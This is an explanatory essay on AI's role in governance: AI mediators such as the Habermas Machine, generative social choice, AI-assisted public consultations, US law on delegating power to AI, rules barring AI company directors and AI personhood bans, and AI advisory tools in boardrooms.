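Researchers have begun to simulate legislators as well as voters. For his doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) built AI agents to represent 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, using their speeches and votes from 2003 to 2023. For twelve legislative projects that later went to a popular vote, agents from the same party commented on draft statements over five rounds. In each round, an AI mediator, which gathers people's opinions and proposes statements they can jointly accept, revised the text. The final statements often reflected more of the party's internal factions than its official press release did, mainly for left and centre parties.

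The comparison favours the machine because the simulated lawmakers who judged its statements had also shaped them with their comments. Press officers wrote without those comments, and they usually want to hide a party's divisions. The agents also didn't decide anything. Gudiño-Rosero gave each one its lawmaker's real vote and kept its position fixed throughout, reasoning that the agents should not replace a politician's judgment. They could therefore help a party describe its disagreements, but they never gave up one thing to get another, as legislators do.

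Other projects have put forward a single AI to represent the whole electorate. Gudiño and colleagues list SAM in New Zealand, Alisa in Russia and Leader Lars in Denmark among those that attracted more media attention than votes. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, a campaign for an AI mayor won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", promising to take instructions from residents through a chatbot, and received 179 votes.

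People are more open to the idea in surveys. In a 2019 survey cited by Gudiño and colleagues, a quarter of respondents in eight European countries favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Some of them may just have disliked the candidates on offer. But people also say things in surveys that they don't act on, and digital twins learn mostly from surveys and interviews. When Park and colleagues had people play games for real money, their twins predicted the choices no better than guessing the average every time.

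## AI that helps people find agreement

AI mediators can work with real people, not only with simulated Swiss lawmakers. People have to do more with a mediator than with a digital twin, because they write the opinions it starts from and can reject what it proposes. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, built by a team mostly from Google DeepMind and named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom.

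### From five opinions to one statement

Suppose a town asks five residents whether to close Main Street to cars. Each spends five minutes privately writing a paragraph that gives a position and some reasons, and they never speak to one another. A language model drafts perhaps 32 candidate group statements from the five paragraphs. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts from each resident's paragraph how that resident would rank the statements.

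Say there are only three candidates: A would close the street for good, B would close it on summer Saturdays, and C would keep it open but widen the pavements. The model predicts that two residents prefer A, then B, then C; two prefer C, then B, then A; and one prefers B, then A, then C. The system compares the candidates in pairs. B beats both A and C by three to two, so B wins, although only one resident would put it first.

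The system counts these predicted votes with the Schulze method, which picks the candidate that beats every other one head to head whenever one exists, and has a procedure for choosing a winner when none does. Near-identical candidates don't split the vote under this method, which matters because a language model can easily write ten versions of the same sentence.

The residents then rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner. A shopkeeper might write that lorries need access before ten in the morning. The models use the criticisms to write new statements, and the residents rank those, then choose between the old winner and the new one. The whole round takes about 15 minutes. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit the simulated election, more than any other part of the system, with producing statements that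 people endorse.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The lead is modest, and these mediators were not professionals. The machine also wrote longer statements, which raised its ratings, but participants still endorsed its statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

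The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. A group that splits four to one scores 60 points, and one that splits three to two scores 20. After mediation, the score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In 75 other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and the score did not change.

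Mediation therefore helped groups converge, which exposure to other opinions did not do. The procedure rather than the AI may have caused this, because groups also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement was preferred to the AI's.

The machine gave weight to both majority and minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Participants' own views still moved more often towards the majority.

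The team repeated the test with 200 people chosen to match the UK population, who met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The asylum position gained a majority within a one-hour session, so it matters whether the machine swayed participants. The researchers found no link between the slant of its statements and the way opinions moved, which makes it less likely that the machine swayed them but does not rule it out. Participants heard from no experts, and the machine does not check facts.

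### Objections and the problem of size

The 200-person assembly confirmed the earlier results, but the same team ran both studies. Critics have mostly questioned the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recounts Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that the machine keeps participants apart and limits them to writing opinions and rating texts. Tessler and colleagues accept part of this in their 2026 paper. Writing in private protects people from social pressure, but it gives them little chance to build trust. That loss seems tolerable if a group only needs an agreed text, but it is more serious if the participants are neighbours who have to live with the result.

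Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that participants may trust the machine because they think it is objective and misunderstand the choices its designers made, according to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*. By contrast, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, found in a German survey experiment that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it. Both problems can occur together, because if people who distrust AI stay away, those who remain may trust it too much.

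The experiments used groups of about five, and results from larger groups are less encouraging. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which favours the technology, adds that the order in which a model receives the opinions can affect its summary.

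Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each group of ten tables, and finally for all the groups together. Residents could check the statement from their own table, which nobody can do with a summary of 1,000 opinions. But if 100 residents shared an unusual view and one sat at each table, that view could disappear everywhere in the first round, even though there were enough of them to fill ten tables.

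### Five statements for 100 people

Generative social choice avoids this problem by producing a short list of statements instead of one. In the version from *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), the list must represent the population proportionally. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

Suppose 60 of the 100 want Main Street closed and 40 want it open. The five most popular statements might all favour closing it, since each would have 60 supporters. Under the proportional rule, the 60 can claim three of the five places and the 40 the other two.

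The procedure looks for a statement and a group of 20 people that make the group's least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. It adds that statement to the list, removes those 20 people and repeats the search among the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20. For each search, a language model writes statements for groups of people and predicts how each person would rate a statement.

Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting list has a property they call balanced justified representation. Write *u*(*i*, *s*) for person *i*'s rating of statement *s*, and *w*(*i*) for the statement that answers for person *i*. With *n* people and *k* statements, there is no group of at least *n*/*k* people, statement *s* and rating *t* for which every member of the group has

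*u*(*i*, *s*) ≥ *t* and *u*(*i*, *w*(*i*)) < *t*.

In the example, no 20 people can all rate some other statement at 5 or more while each is left with one they rate below 5. If such a group existed, all 20 would still have been in the pool just before the search removed the first of them, so it could have picked the statement they all rated at 5 or more. It must therefore have picked one that everyone it removed rated at 5 or more. This contradicts the assumption, because the first member to leave would have been left with a statement they rated at 5 or more.

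The guarantee does not cover a group of 19, and the last 20 people in the pool may have little in common. The proof also assumes that the model makes no errors. In tests, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6, and it put 86.7% of pairs of ratings in the right order. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves looser guarantees for models whose errors stay within known limits.

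Fish and colleagues ran a pilot on abortion policy in August 2024. They collected long written answers from 100 US residents and turned the answers into five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed unease about abortion but supported allowing it in cases of special hardship. The researchers then asked 100 other people to rate the statements and assigned 20 of them to each statement to make the ratings as high as possible. Of these 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

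Those figures are less impressive next to the results of a simple alternative. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings and three felt less than well represented. The two lists differed more in how many people shared a complaint. For each list, the researchers looked for the largest group whose members all gave the same statement from the other list the top rating, "exceptionally", and rated their own assigned statement lower. That group had five members under the proportional method and nine under the simple one, both well short of the 20 needed to break the rule.

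For important decisions, Fish and colleagues would add a check that does not depend on the model. Participants would vote on one another's statements, and the organisers would adopt the list only if the votes revealed no group of 20 that it had neglected. Even a perfect list would not settle the decision, because a legislature cannot enact three statements for abortion rights and one against.

### Bowling Green, California and Japan

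Governments have so far used simpler tools. In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, asked anyone who lived, worked or spent time there what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. People posted ideas on Polis, an open-source platform, and voted on other people's. According to Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes in 33 days, or about 131 each.

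AI did not mediate between these residents. After voting closed, a tool called Sensemaker, which Google's Jigsaw unit built on its Gemini model, grouped the ideas by theme and measured how far people agreed on each, as Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* describes. The report had 12 topics and 70 subtopics. More than 80% of the votes on redeveloping the riverfront were positive, the head of the county government told Bowling Green Daily News, in *What Could BG Be?*

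Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) presents the consultation as part of an effort to identify shared priorities and recommend projects. The residents' answers therefore became part of the planning process, but it is unclear whether the county has funded or dropped any project because of them. Officials may well have wanted to redevelop the riverfront even without the consultation.

California's programme, Engaged California, began with recovery from the 2025 Los Angeles fires. In its *Legislative report 2025*, the California Office of Data and Innovation credits the programme with helping to shape the response. The support package for households included waivers and deferrals of fees that can exceed $20,000 per home. The state waived the fees after residents discussed the recovery, but this does not show that the discussion caused the waivers.

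The second round asked state employees how to make government more efficient. All 247,000 could take part, according to QOSHE's *Good news* (2026), a copy of a newspaper column. More than 1,450 did, or about 0.6%, and they contributed over 2,500 ideas. Researchers drew up categories by hand, and an AI then sorted the ideas into them. The team gave up on ranking the ideas because the data could not support it, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI*. The team also recorded its instructions to the model so that others could audit them.

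The office says the ideas are already informing programmes such as a fellowship for innovators in government. This claim is more specific than the one about the fires, though "informing" could mean very little. In May 2026, the state opened a third round, on AI policy, to all Californians (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026).

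Schneier and Sanders cite Takahiro Anno, a member of the Japanese Diet (the national parliament), whose party, Team Mirai, builds its own AI applications for engaging with voters. They give no example of a vote or policy that changed as a result. A party with a seat in parliament can at least act on what voters tell it without waiting for a ministry to take an interest, but it can also ignore answers that don't suit it, and a rival party has no obvious reason to trust its summaries.

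### Who sets the terms

Whoever chooses the question has power before anyone writes an opinion. California asked its employees how to make government efficient, which invites different answers from asking what government should do. For the Habermas Machine, a language model drafted the questions from a few examples, and the designers removed any that were likely to provoke offensive comments, so the test may have left out some of the most bitter disputes. Warren County's open question gave residents more freedom, but somebody had to sort the thousands of ideas that came in.

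Organisers also choose whom to invite, and participation is voluntary. The 1,450 Californian employees who took part may have been unusually public-spirited or unusually annoyed. A random sample helps, but a model's predictions can still be wrong for some participants. Tessler and colleagues warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, whose preferences would then be counted less reliably.

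The model that drafts the statements determines their wording. Residents can rank only the statements they see, and the Habermas Machine had no mechanism to ensure its candidate statements covered the range of opinion. If no draft mentions deliveries, the shopkeeper can complain in the next round, but only if she notices the omission.

The same preferences can produce different results under different counting rules. With the five rankings about Main Street, the Schulze method chose B, the summer Saturdays. Under the instant-runoff rule used in some American elections, B would be eliminated first because it has only one first-choice vote. That vote would pass to A, the permanent closure, which would win three to two. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine had a similar setting, which could count everyone's satisfaction equally or count only the least satisfied person's. Engineers can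 change such a setting in a minute, so an elected body should choose it in public before seeing people's answers.

### Committee, adviser or second chamber

The Habermas Machine might replace the part of a legislative committee's work in which members look for wording that most of them can sign, provided they could still amend the result. It does not do the committee's other work of questioning witnesses, bargaining with other committees and settling details. A statement in favour of summer Saturdays, for example, leaves open who pays for the diversion signs and where the buses go. Tessler and colleagues do not intend the machine to make binding policy.

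The case for using the results to inform a committee is easier to make. A proportional list is usually more useful for this than a single statement, because members can also see what people disagree about and roughly how many hold each view. If the organisers verify who took part, the list would be better evidence than a pile of letters that one campaigner may have generated.

Tessler and colleagues point to the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which changed after consultation with patients, doctors and others. The process took 20 years. AI could shorten the reading and drafting, but the consultation mattered because the people in charge of the rules acted on it. A committee could commit in advance to answering each statement on the list in writing, which would at least make the statements harder to ignore.

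A second chamber of citizens would need a regular membership and some formal power, such as the right to delay a bill. We the People, a project by Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, comes closest to testing such a membership, though it has no legislative power. It recruited about 2,500 Americans at random from every congressional district, according to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*.

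The time needed would be manageable if the chamber considered only bills about to pass. Congress enacted fewer than 300 in 2023–24, and at 15 minutes each they would take a member at most 75 hours over two years. But that estimate doesn't include time to read the bills or hear from experts. As *Habermolt* points out, AI speeds up the mediator's work without reducing what participants must read and write. Having digital twins do the reading and writing would bring back the twins' errors.

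Formal power would also change how people behave. Participants in the experiments had little reason to lie, but a member who could delay a farm bill might overstate her objections to shift the statement toward her position. Lobbyists would soon learn which phrases influenced the model's output. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well the system would resist such manipulation. The chamber would also depend on whoever supplied and maintained its mediator, and voters could not vote that supplier out.

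## Which governing roles the law reserves for human beings

A citizens' chamber with the power to delay federal bills would need an amendment to the US Constitution, whether people or software mediated its debates. Other ways of giving power to AI would need only an ordinary law, a change in a chamber's rules, or no legal change. The law distinguishes between a natural person, meaning a human being, and a legal person, meaning anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. A corporation is a legal person, so it can own land and sue, but it can't sit in Congress or on the board of a Delaware corporation. Making an AI a legal person would not, by itself, qualify it for either office.

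### Members of Congress and the steps to a law

A member of the House must be at least 25, have been a US citizen for seven years and live in the state that elects her. A senator must be at least 30 and have been a citizen for nine years. The Supreme Court has held that neither Congress nor the states can add to these qualifications.

The US Constitution does not expressly require members of Congress to be human, because the framers had no reason to consider anything else. It refers to members as persons and requires them to be citizens, and under the Fourteenth Amendment people become citizens by birth or naturalisation. Congress might try to naturalise an AI by statute, and each chamber judges its own members' qualifications. No court has ruled on this, but the text is so plainly written for human beings that only an amendment would be a secure basis for an AI member.

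To make a law, both chambers of Congress must pass the same text and present it to the president. He can sign it or send it back, and if he sends it back, two-thirds of each chamber can override him. If he does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented him from returning it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one chamber cancel certain executive decisions by its own vote. The Court's reasoning would also rule out an AI whose output changed federal statutes directly.

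### Whether a member could let software vote

From May 2020 until the end of 2022, a U.S. House member who was absent because of the pandemic could send the clerk a signed letter naming a colleague to vote for her. She had to give exact instructions for each vote, so the proxy had no discretion, and no colleague could act for more than ten absentees. Software could not have served as a proxy because only another member could fill the role.

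Kevin McCarthy, then the House Republican leader, sued Speaker Nancy Pelosi over the arrangement. He argued that the Constitution requires members to be physically present to form a quorum, the majority that each chamber needs to do business. A federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case in 2021 without settling that question. The Constitution shields members from lawsuits over legislative acts, and the court held that making and applying the voting rules were such acts.

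Texas had more success at first when it challenged a large spending act that the House had passed in December 2022 using proxy votes, with fewer than half the members in the chamber. In 2024 a federal judge barred the government from enforcing part of the act against Texas. A divided panel of the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed his decision in August 2025, holding that a quorum does not require physical presence.

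Neither lawsuit concerned a proxy that makes choices. Suppose a member wants software to vote for every bill that helps small farms. No rule prevents the software from advising her how to vote if she presses the button herself. If it only transmits a choice she has made, it does much the same job as the electronic voting system the House has used since 1973. But if it decides which bills help small farms and votes accordingly, it has discretion that the proxies of 2020 lacked.

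The House's rules forbid members to authorise anyone else to cast their votes, but a majority could change those rules, because each chamber sets its own procedures. Opponents of such a change would reply that the Constitution gives the vote to the member, so she must make the choice herself. Their argument seems stronger, but a court might never rule on it. Since 1892, courts have generally accepted the presiding officers' signatures on a bill as proof that Congress passed it. Courts would also have trouble finding out who had chosen a vote if the member claimed it as her own.

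### What Congress may hand to others

Despite the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let others fill in a law's details if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court set this test in 1928 in *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States*. Congress had told the president to adjust import duties by up to half to equalise American and foreign production costs. President Calvin Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, from four cents a pound to six. The court upheld the increase because Congress had chosen the policy and left the president to find the facts.

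The test has rarely constrained Congress. The Supreme Court has only twice struck down statutes for failing it, both times in 1935. One of those statutes let trade groups propose codes of fair competition for whole industries, which the president could approve with almost no guidance from Congress. In 1943, by contrast, the court let a commission regulate broadcasting in the "public interest".

Courts are stricter when the power goes to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which large coal producers and miners could set wages and hours for their competitors. Private bodies may still help a government agency if the agency keeps authority over their work.

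The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned both kinds of delegation. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecommunications companies for a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Each quarter, a private non-profit estimates how much the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the charge. The Fifth Circuit had found this double delegation unconstitutional.

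The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "[n]o impermissible transfer of authority has occurred", quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* (2025). The statute gave the FCC enough guidance, and the FCC kept ultimate authority over the private administrator, according to Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Federal Communications Commission, et al., Petitioners v. Consumers' Research, et al*.

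The FCC's regulations treat the administrator's estimates as approved if the agency takes no action within 14 days. Critics complained that the FCC accepted whatever it received. But the ruling suggests that an official's power to reject a private body's work matters more than how often she uses it. An agency that buys an AI system from a private supplier could formally keep the same power and use it just as rarely.

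A writer for Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, suggests that the court has left the nondelegation doctrine loose because it can limit delegation in other ways, such as through its *Loper Bright* ruling on ambiguous statutes. Under its "major questions doctrine", an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. These limits would probably restrict an agency's use of AI sooner than the nondelegation doctrine, because they apply even when the statute contains an acceptable principle.

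### The case for lawful algorithms

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr applied these doctrines to machine learning in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They concluded that agencies could lawfully use algorithms, even to decide some individual cases automatically, as long as officials remained in charge of the system.

Coglianese and Lehr argue that the goal given to a machine-learning system easily counts as an intelligible principle. Programmers have to state that goal in mathematical form, such as predicting which mines will have accidents with as few errors as possible, which makes it far more precise than "the public interest". They also argue that courts distrust private delegates because those delegates may put their own interests first, whereas an algorithm has no business interests. They liken the algorithm to a measuring instrument, a kind of tool officials have always relied on.

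They also consider due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Courts weigh what a person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision, and the cost of further safeguards. An accurate algorithm could do well on this test, since human officials also make mistakes and hearings cost money.

Coglianese and Lehr are more cautious about using algorithms to write general rules. An agency has to explain why it expects a rule to work, but a system that predicts accidents may not show what causes them. Someone must also make a value judgment about how many unnecessary inspections are worth one prevented accident.

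Their argument fits large language models less well. An official can ask a chatbot to propose fair safety rules, and it will answer even though no one has stated a mathematical goal. The instruction is as vague as "the public interest", and the model interprets it using whatever it learned in training. Even if the software has no business to protect, its supplier does, and may also sell to the mining companies. The case for lawful algorithms is therefore much stronger for a purpose-built accident predictor than for a general model that writes regulations.

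### From a drafted bill to rules at will

If Congress passes a 900-page farm bill that an AI model wrote and no member read, and the president signs it, the bill is as valid as any other statute. The Constitution does not regulate who drafts a bill, and the model's text has no legal force until elected officials enact it. But Congress could not pass a one-page act giving legal force to whatever farm bill the model produces each January, because members would be voting on a text that did not yet exist.

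Suppose a model sets a tariff using the formula from the 1928 case. The duty in the statute is four cents a pound, so the model can set it anywhere from two to six cents. It estimates that a pound of the chemical costs 13 cents to make in the United States and six cents abroad. The difference is seven cents, but the limit caps the duty at six. Congress has supplied both the principle and the limit, so the delegation is narrower than many that courts have upheld.

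The model still has some discretion over, for example, which foreign factories to count and whether to use a year in which fuel was unusually cheap. If it put the foreign cost at eight cents, the duty would be five cents instead of six. The arrangement would probably be lawful if an official approved the method, could reject the result, and had to defend it when importers sued.

A statute that let the model make final decisions would face another obstacle. Under the Constitution, anyone who exercises significant federal authority must be an officer properly appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that certain patent judges could not make final decisions for the executive branch unless a superior officer could review them. It would be odd for the court to require such review for human judges but not for a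 model.

If Congress authorised an AI to enact any rule it judged good for the country, the statute would give it no intelligible principle to follow, and its rules would bypass both chambers and the president. Better drafting could not fix this, because the scheme is meant to have no limits. The scheme would need a constitutional amendment, which normally takes two-thirds of each chamber to propose and always takes three-quarters of the states to ratify.

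The boundary is hardest to draw for broad but limited powers. Human commissioners who may regulate broadcasting in the public interest can probably adopt rules that an AI has written for that purpose, provided they can give their own reasons for adopting them. Over time, the AI could determine most of the policy without Congress delegating any power to it.

### Company directors in three jurisdictions

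Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law requires each director to be a natural person. In 2022, 68% of the Fortune 500 were Delaware companies, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Section 141(a) puts the company's business under the board's direction, so directors can leave much of the work to managers or software, but they remain responsible for directing it. A guide in the National Law Review concludes that AI may help a director prepare but cannot replace her judgment.

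The natural-person rule excludes both companies and machines from Delaware boards. In *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, Heminway (2026) reviews an article by the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li, who would let AI systems serve as a minority of a board's independent directors. Li accepts that lawmakers would first have to drop the natural-person requirement. She would also reserve some seats for human beings and let shareholders sue the AI directors. Heminway is not persuaded that boards should have AI directors and thinks many questions remain open.

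No federal constitutional principle protects section 141(b). Delaware's legislature could repeal it, though the state constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house to change the general corporation law. The legislature could also leave the section in place and create a different kind of company. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill, would let an AI agent manage a new type of company outside the corporation law, which is in Title 8. Fasken reports that the bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027. In medicine, by contrast, a Delaware law that took effect in April 2026 bars nonhuman entities from holding licences as nurses or physicians, according to Morrison Foerster, a law firm.

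British law is looser than Delaware's. The Companies Act 2006 requires at least one of a company's directors to be a natural person, but other companies have been able to fill the remaining seats. Parliament passed a general ban on companies serving as directors in 2015, but governments left it unimplemented for years. An AI cannot take a seat, because it is neither a human being nor a company. But a company that holds a seat could have an AI decide all its votes, as long as the board also has at least one human director.

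British law also recognises a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the board usually follows and who can owe the same duties as an official director. Software can't be a shadow director because it is not a person, but a supplier who deliberately controlled the software's instructions might be one, and shareholders could then sue that supplier.

Kazakhstan's rule is as strict as Delaware's, but it did not prevent the state's wealth fund from announcing that SKAI, an AI system, had joined its board. An association of minority shareholders asked the country's financial regulator about the appointment and asked the prosecutor general for a legal opinion. The regulator replied that under article 54(1) of the law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person can be a director, including at state-owned companies. It added that an independent director needs professional judgment and personal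 responsibility, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. When TASS reported the reply in January 2026, the fund's website still listed SKAI among its leaders.

### State laws against AI personhood

Legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal status, and four of those states have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho acted first, in 2022, with a law that also covered animals and the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023, and Utah in 2024. Fox News reports that Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies to recognise any nonhuman, including land and bodies of water, as a legal person.

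Tennessee's law became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026, after a House vote of 93 to 2. It excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the word "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. The sponsors justified the bill by citing companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates in Wyoming and abroad who had tried to run AI systems for office, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

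A law that reserves an office for human beings might change little. In 2024 Victor Miller stood for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot make the decisions. The state's top election official objected that only a qualified voter could hold the office, but Miller was one, and he appeared on the ballot. If he had won, the legal mayor would have been a human being who did what his software recommended.

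According to AI Frontiers, the enacted laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. They do not address whether something that isn't a legal person may run a corporation, which is itself a legal person. The law may therefore not cover the robot chief executives that alarmed Tennessee's sponsors, although ordinary company law can still keep AI off the board.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would forbid an AI to serve as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity and would void any such appointment, according to an analysis by the Ohio Legislature. Missouri's House Bill 1746 proposes a similar ban, according to the Missouri House of Representatives. A ban on AI managers would go further than Delaware's section 141(b), which covers only directors.

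Neither state had enacted its bill by September 2026. In November, Thad Claggett, chairman of the Ohio committee that handles AI legislation, said none of the eight AI bills before it was ready for a vote, with a deadline in mid-December, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. Claggett is a leading supporter of denying AI personhood. Oklahoma's House passed its personhood bill by 94 to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) lists the bill's last action on 21 April, when it had still not become law.

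AI Frontiers opposes broad bans on AI personhood because a limited form might one day help the law control advanced agents. If an agent acted in a way no human could have foreseen, a victim might be unable to prove that anyone was at fault. An agent with its own property could pay damages, and might behave better if it stood to lose that property. The article acknowledges that owners could use such an agent to escape liability, and that a company could create many legal persons by copying its agents. According to the article, today's language models don't warrant personhood.

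Copying AI agents is most dangerous if they have political rights, because a company that could create a million voters could win an election. A legislature could avoid this danger by letting AI agents be sued but barring them from voting and holding office. Laws that deny AI any legal personhood rule out this combination, although a later legislature could repeal them by an ordinary vote.

### When a human signature is enough

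Many of these rules require a human being to hold an office or approve a decision, but few require that person to spend any time thinking about it. For example, Justice Department lawyers advised in 2005 that the president could tell a subordinate to attach his signature to a bill, even by machine, provided he made the decision to sign himself. He could presumably make that decision by accepting an AI's recommendation without reading the bill. Members of Congress can also vote on an AI's recommendation without reading the bill.

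In theory, agency officials have a stricter duty. The Supreme Court held in 1936, in a dispute over what stockyards could charge farmers, that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the responsible official must consider the evidence. When the dispute returned in 1941, the court said judges should not question the official about how he had reached his decision. An outsider can therefore rarely prove that an official neglected this duty.

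AI could make it easier to prove that an official approved a decision without reviewing it, because software often records when a user opened a file and for how long. A log might show that an official approved 300 tariff changes in ten minutes. Courts sometimes look behind an official explanation when there is strong evidence of bad faith. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. More often, a court would examine only whether the written reasons made sense, and an AI could write those reasons too.

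In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without having read the agreement. The state legislature responded the next year by letting companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. The exemption doesn't cover bad faith, which includes knowingly ignoring one's duties. A director who let an AI choose all her votes could therefore still be liable, but shareholders would have to prove that she knew she was neglecting her duties.

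## AI in the boardroom

Boards have so far used AI mostly for advice. Directors have always relied on advice, most of it from the managers they supervise, and AI gives them a second source. A director who lets an AI choose all her votes, however, may be neglecting her duties. A few organisations have announced AI board members, some with a vote and some without.

### What directors know about their own company

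Suppose a maker of kitchen equipment wants to buy a rival for £200 million. Its managers send the directors 300 pages of papers five days before the meeting. The case for the deal depends on a forecast that the rival's sales will grow 8% a year. The managers chose the forecast, the consultants who checked it and the alternatives in the papers. They would also run a larger company if the deal went through. The outside directors spend perhaps two days a month on the company and have no forecast of their own.

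An AI tool could read all 300 pages along with ten years of earlier board papers. It might report that the managers promised similar growth for their last two purchases and achieved 3%. A director could then ask it to recalculate the deal at 4%, or to make the best case against buying. None of this takes much judgment, but part-time directors rarely do it. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a director who asks an AI to argue against every deal at a company that makes many acquisitions. Another company's chief executive has it play an activist investor, who buys shares to demand changes.

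The tool helps less with what managers leave out. If the rival's biggest customer is about to leave and no paper mentions it, a system that reads only the papers won't detect it. It would need access to contracts, accounts and correspondence, which managers usually control. They may have good reason to limit that access, since a board is supposed to supervise managers without doing their jobs. A board that wants an independent source of information would have to set the tool's access and standing instructions itself.

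Better tools could also raise the standard expected of directors. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, argues that directors may find it harder to justify missing a risk that available software could have identified. Courts have raised standards this way before. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug operators supplied radios.

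Directors have more protection than tug owners, however, since many Delaware companies exempt them from paying damages for carelessness. Investors who vote on directors' re-election would therefore probably raise the standard before judges did. A cautious director may also prefer not to ask an AI tool about risks, because if it lists forty and one of them later ruins the company, there will be a record that the board was warned. Jørgensen suggests that the extra personal risk could leave fewer people willing to serve.

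### Lloyds's board agent and the survey evidence

In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent in its boardroom. Executives and directors use it to plan agendas, analyse material before meetings and check their reasoning for bias. Quinn's *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First* reports that the agent can read confidential papers. Its developer trained it to give guidance on cybersecurity, sustainability, finance and mergers, according to ScotlandIS's *Lloyds Banking Group becomes first FTSE 100 firm to bring AI*.

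Nicola Putland, Lloyds' director of corporate governance, described the bank's use of AI more modestly than the headlines did, telling Retail Banker International that it was "trialling AI tools" to help people prepare for discussions. On that description, the agent is a tool with a limited advisory role. Its influence would be hard to measure from outside, because the minutes don't show which of a director's questions it prompted.

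An AI agent that plans a board's agendas may have more influence than the task suggests. A board meets for a few hours at a time, and an item placed last, after a long argument about pay, may get ten minutes. If the agent recommends the order and the time for each item, and the chair usually accepts, it affects which of management's plans the board examines closely. The chair can change the order, but she would first have to notice a reason to do so.

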